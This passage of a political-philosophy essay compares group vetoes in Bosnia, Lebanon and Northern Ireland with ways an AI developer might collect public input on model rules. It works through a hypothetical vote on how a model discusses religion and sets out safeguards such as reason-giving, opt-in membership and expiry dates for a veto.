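Young faced this problem herself, because she regarded identities as fluid and overlapping. *Representing groups, deconstructing identities* points out that this view of identity is the hardest to combine with support for group representation. Ferguson (2026), in *Justice and the politics of identity*, finds that Young's work also offers a way to define groups by their position in society instead of their identity. Lebanese couples who can't marry in their own country share such a position, whatever they believe. But on Ferguson's reading, representing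 marginalised identities can't by itself end structural injustice, so this approach gives little support to a permanent group veto.

An AI procedure can recognise a group by its members' shared objection, without a theory of identity. Moulin's rule lets any large enough coalition block the options it likes least, and it might have changed the result in Lebanon in March 2026. Deputies had suggested five different extensions of parliament's term, and about a third of those voting opposed the longest. If all these opponents had ranked it last among the five, they could have blocked it. Under the same rule, Serbs in Bosnia could have ruled out three of ten proposed anthem texts, but not all ten.

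But people can object firmly for bad reasons, including hostility to another group. O'Flynn and Russell accept that each community can judge how important an issue is to its own members, but they deny that this is enough to justify a veto, because a veto also decides the matter for everyone else.

### Why Dayton named three peoples

The power to wreck an agreement is the least attractive ground, but it best explains the list in Bosnia's constitution:

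| Ground | Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs | Roma and Jews |
|---|---|---|
| Specially affected | On some laws | On some laws |
| Likely to be outvoted | Croats and Serbs | Yes |
| Wronged or vulnerable | Yes, to different degrees | Yes |
| Able to wreck the peace | Yes | No |
| Shared firm objection | On some laws | On some laws |

Only the fourth row separates the groups that got a veto from those that didn't. Bosniak, Croat and Serb leaders had armies that could resume the war, while Roma and Jews had none. This fits the history of the talks, in which the mediators accepted the reserved offices only because some of the warring parties insisted.

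Agarin describes the same pattern in power-sharing settlements generally, where the groups left out are "only served peace, not democracy". A group's size also matters, because larger groups can usually raise larger armies. But in 1991 about 8 percent of Bosnians, roughly half as many as the Croats, belonged to none of the three main peoples. Though numerous enough to deserve attention, they had no army or common leadership.

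In Lebanon, the power to wreck explains the blocking third better than it explains the seats in parliament. The opposition got the eleven ministers that gave it a blocking third in 2008 only after Hezbollah's fighters had seized much of western Beirut, and a weakened Hezbollah had no blocking third in 2025. But Armenian Catholics and Evangelicals each have a guaranteed seat in parliament, though neither group could have started a war.

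Giving in to such threats can be right. Roma and Jews also gained from the end of the war in Bosnia, and a fairer constitution would have protected nobody if the armies had rejected it. But giving in rewards groups for being dangerous, and the reason for it weakens once the danger passes.

AI developers face milder versions of this power. A government can ban a model, and a large religious organisation can call for a boycott. A developer that negotiates a deal with either should tell the public about it and not present it as the result of a fair procedure.

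### Who chooses the veto holders

Instead of choosing among these grounds, a developer could let the public vote on which groups should hold a veto, but someone would first have to decide who votes. American adults might choose different groups than a worldwide sample would. A second vote could settle who takes part in the first, but someone would have to decide who votes in that one too, and so on.

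Bachmann and colleagues run into this regress when they discuss how much weight different stakeholders should have at each stage of building a model. They want people to settle such questions democratically, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts, but the developer would still need a rule for choosing the council.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, argue that the regress wrongly assumes a decision is democratic only if people also chose its rules democratically, and the rules for choosing those rules, and so on. Since nobody can hold infinitely many votes, no decision could ever be democratic on this assumption. Their counterexample is a monarch who guarantees everyone an equal say just before giving up power. If the citizens then debate an issue freely and decide it unanimously, their decision is democratic even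 though they never voted for the rule that gave them an equal say.

This reply is convincing, so a developer can choose the first group of participants without a prior vote. But that doesn't make every choice a good one. A monarch who gave the vote only to landowners would also have ended the regress. Goodin makes a similar point against the view that democratic theory must accept whatever boundaries history has drawn. On that view, a country where one person in a thousand can vote would be as democratic as one where every adult can.

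Valentini doubts that any single principle can determine who should take part in every decision, and thinks it depends on the purpose of the activity and the circumstances. For a widely used model, the developer could reasonably start with a broad sample of people in which no group has a veto. The participants could then consider whether some group needs one. If the developer started with a list of veto holders instead, those groups could block later changes to the list, as veto-holding groups can in Bosnia. However, the participants in a broad sample may refuse to protect an unpopular minority, so some protections should not depend on the participants' vote.

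### A vote on how a model discusses religion

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people how its model should discuss religion. One proposed rule says that the model should not try to talk users out of leaving their faith. The participants vote as follows:

| Participants | Number | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Faith A | 450 | 360 |
| Faith B | 200 | 90 |
| Faith C | 50 | 35 |
| Converts | 40 | 38 |
| People of mixed religious background | 60 | 54 |
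| Non-believers | 200 | 190 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **767** |

Converts have the best claim to be specially affected by this rule, because they know what it is like to leave a faith. They would have a weaker claim over a rule on how the model summarises Faith C's teachings, where Faith C's own members would have more at stake, particularly if few outsiders knew enough to notice a mistake.

Vulnerability depends on the country. Faith A might be the state religion in one place and a persecuted minority in another, and some countries punish people for leaving or insulting a religion. A worldwide list of vulnerable faiths would therefore be wrong somewhere. Recognising groups by their power to wreck would favour Faith B if a supportive government could ban the model. Converts have no government behind them, so this criterion would leave them out, much as Dayton left out Roma and Jews.

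One vote isn't enough to establish that a group always loses. The 233 people who didn't support the rule also came from more than one group, since 110 were members of Faith B and 90 were members of Faith A.

**Named vetoes.** If the developer requires a majority in each of the three faiths, Faith B blocks the rule because only 45 percent of its members favour it. The 40 converts can't override this veto, although 38 of them support the rule. If all 40 had joined Faith B and the developer counted them as members, Faith B would have 128 supporters out of 240, or 53 percent, and the rule would pass. The outcome would then depend on whether the converts or the faith's leaders decided who belonged. Lebanese courts faced a similar question when Mohamed Nasser, who had removed his confession from the register, wanted to run for a Shia seat.

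People of mixed background would have to choose one faith or go without a veto. Non-believers could get their own veto, but, like Bosnia's Others, they may have little in common apart from not belonging to the other groups.

**Groups found from votes.** Software that groups people by their votes might find 300 traditional believers from all three faiths and 700 other participants. If 100 of the first group and 667 of the second supported the rule, the rule's group-aware consensus would be about 0.32, far below the cut-off in Anthropic's experiment. This time the traditional believers of all three faiths would block it together. No participant would have to declare a religion, but the converts would be counted in the larger group, so nobody would see that the people with the most experience of leaving a faith had supported the rule.

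**Open coalitions.** If participants ranked ten versions of the rule, Moulin's method would let a coalition of 233 block the two it liked least, and one version would still pass. The 40 converts alone could block none of the ten. If there were a hundred versions, they could block three, or more if members of other groups joined them. The method treats converts fairly as individuals but gives them no extra blocking power for having more at stake.

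**Individual rights.** The developer could instead set some limits that no vote can remove. For example, the model would never tell a user's relatives that the user had converted, guess a person's religion from their surname, or help anyone harass people over their beliefs. A convert, a person of mixed background and a member of Faith A would have the same protection, without having to prove that they belonged to a group. Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, supports this approach, arguing that the limits on what people may do matter more than who makes the decision. Goodin likewise regards some rights as limits that follow from the reasons for having democracy.

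Rights work less well for questions of tone and emphasis. In an example from O'Flynn and Russell, a community fears discrimination if local councils take over the allocation of social housing. Human rights law guarantees adequate housing but not its allocation by a particular level of government, so the community could not use that law to justify a veto. Similarly, a right to accurate information might stop a model from inventing doctrines for Faith C, but would not stop it from mentioning the faith only in connection with scandals.

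The best arrangement is probably to fix a short list of individual rights first, then use open coalitions to choose among several versions of each remaining rule. The developer should still publish the results for each faith and for converts, non-believers and people of mixed background. If Faith C kept losing, everyone could then see it, and the developer would have to explain why. This arrangement fits the advice of Wu and Bodhwani, who think group labels are most useful for defining a population and checking how well a model represents it. They also warn against assuming that each group has one viewpoint.

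Giving vetoes to named groups is the weakest option here. It gives the most power to organised faiths, which already have leaders to speak for them, and the least to people who have changed faith or have none. The best argument for naming groups in a peace agreement is that they would otherwise go on fighting, and that argument does not apply to an AI procedure.

### Safeguards for a named veto

A developer might still want to give a named group a veto if, for instance, members of a small faith would not take part without one. Several safeguards could limit the damage.

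One option is to restrict the veto to certain subjects. Faith B might have a veto over how the model describes its rituals but not over how the model talks to people who want to leave the faith. But the groups would have reason to ask for the longest possible list, and the list could become outdated. O'Flynn and Russell add that reopening a constitution to revise the list could itself cause the deadlock it was meant to prevent. An AI company can revise its list much more easily, which helps when the list is wrong but weakens the guarantee. No list will settle every case, either. Faith B could reply, for example, that its ban on leaving is one of its teachings.

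Veto holders should therefore have to give reasons, and somebody else should judge those reasons. O'Flynn and Russell propose a test based on John Rawls's idea of public reason, under which a group must offer reasons that people outside it could also accept. Faith B could not block the rule merely because its scripture forbids leaving. It might have a case if it showed that the model was pushing teenagers to break with their families, since non-believers can weigh that harm too.

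This test favours people who are good at making secular arguments. Believers who object to pictures of their prophet may care only about the religious prohibition, but they would have to argue that such pictures needlessly insult them. This seems fair when the veto would also bind users who don't share their faith. A group that only wants different treatment for its own members could ask for a setting they can turn on, and would not need to convince anyone else.

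Northern Ireland adopted a similar requirement in 2020. Assembly members who submit a petition of concern must now explain their grounds, and a 14-day consideration period follows. Members submitted no petitions in the next two years, and then the Democratic Unionist Party brought down the government, so O'Flynn and Russell could not say how well the requirement works. The fall from 159 petitions in about two decades to none is encouraging, but it may have happened because the parties had also promised to use petitions only as a last resort.

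The choice of reviewer also matters. Bosnia's Constitutional Court has two judges from each constituent people and three international judges, and Serb politicians have refused to fill vacant Serb seats unless the international judges are removed. O'Flynn and Russell suggest that human rights commissions may do better, although their opinions are not usually binding. An AI developer could appoint an outside panel and publish its opinions. The panel's members should not depend on the developer for their jobs, or they might approve whatever it wants. Sahoo and colleagues would add a right of appeal and protection against retaliation, but they acknowledge that hostile interests could still capture a veto body.

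People should also be able to choose which groups they belong to, including several or none. Converts could then count as members of their new faith without a certificate from its leaders. But people could also use this freedom to manipulate the outcome. If 21 non-believers who supported the rule on leaving said they belonged to Faith B, the group would have 111 supporters out of 221 and could no longer block the rule. The developer could prevent most of this by asking people about their religion before showing them any proposals. If the process is repeated, the developer could also delay changes of group until the next round, much like South Tyrol's waiting period.

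New groups need a way to gain recognition that existing veto holders don't control. The developer might report results separately for any group that at least 50 participants asked to join. The 60 people of mixed background could then form a group but the 40 converts could not, so the developer should recruit more converts for the next round. A larger sample would also be more reliable, since a random sample of 40 could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points if opinion were evenly split. New groups could be defined by people's situation, as Ferguson suggests. For example, people who hide their beliefs from their families could form a group, whatever those beliefs are.

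Finally, a veto should expire on a fixed date unless a new vote renews it, and its holders should have only ordinary votes on renewal. Goodin argues that one generation of voters has no right to bind the next, and the same reasoning applies to future users of a model. Automatic expiry matters more than a promised review. Burundi's quotas continued after the deadline for their evaluation had passed, and Lebanon's constitution calls for an end to confessional politics without setting a deadline. A developer could set every group veto to expire when it replaces the model's constitution.

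An expiry date on a veto puts vulnerable groups at risk, because a hostile majority can wait for the veto to lapse. The protections that people need for their safety should therefore be individual rights that do not expire. For example, a convert whose family might turn violent needs every version of the model to keep the conversion secret, however the next group of participants votes.
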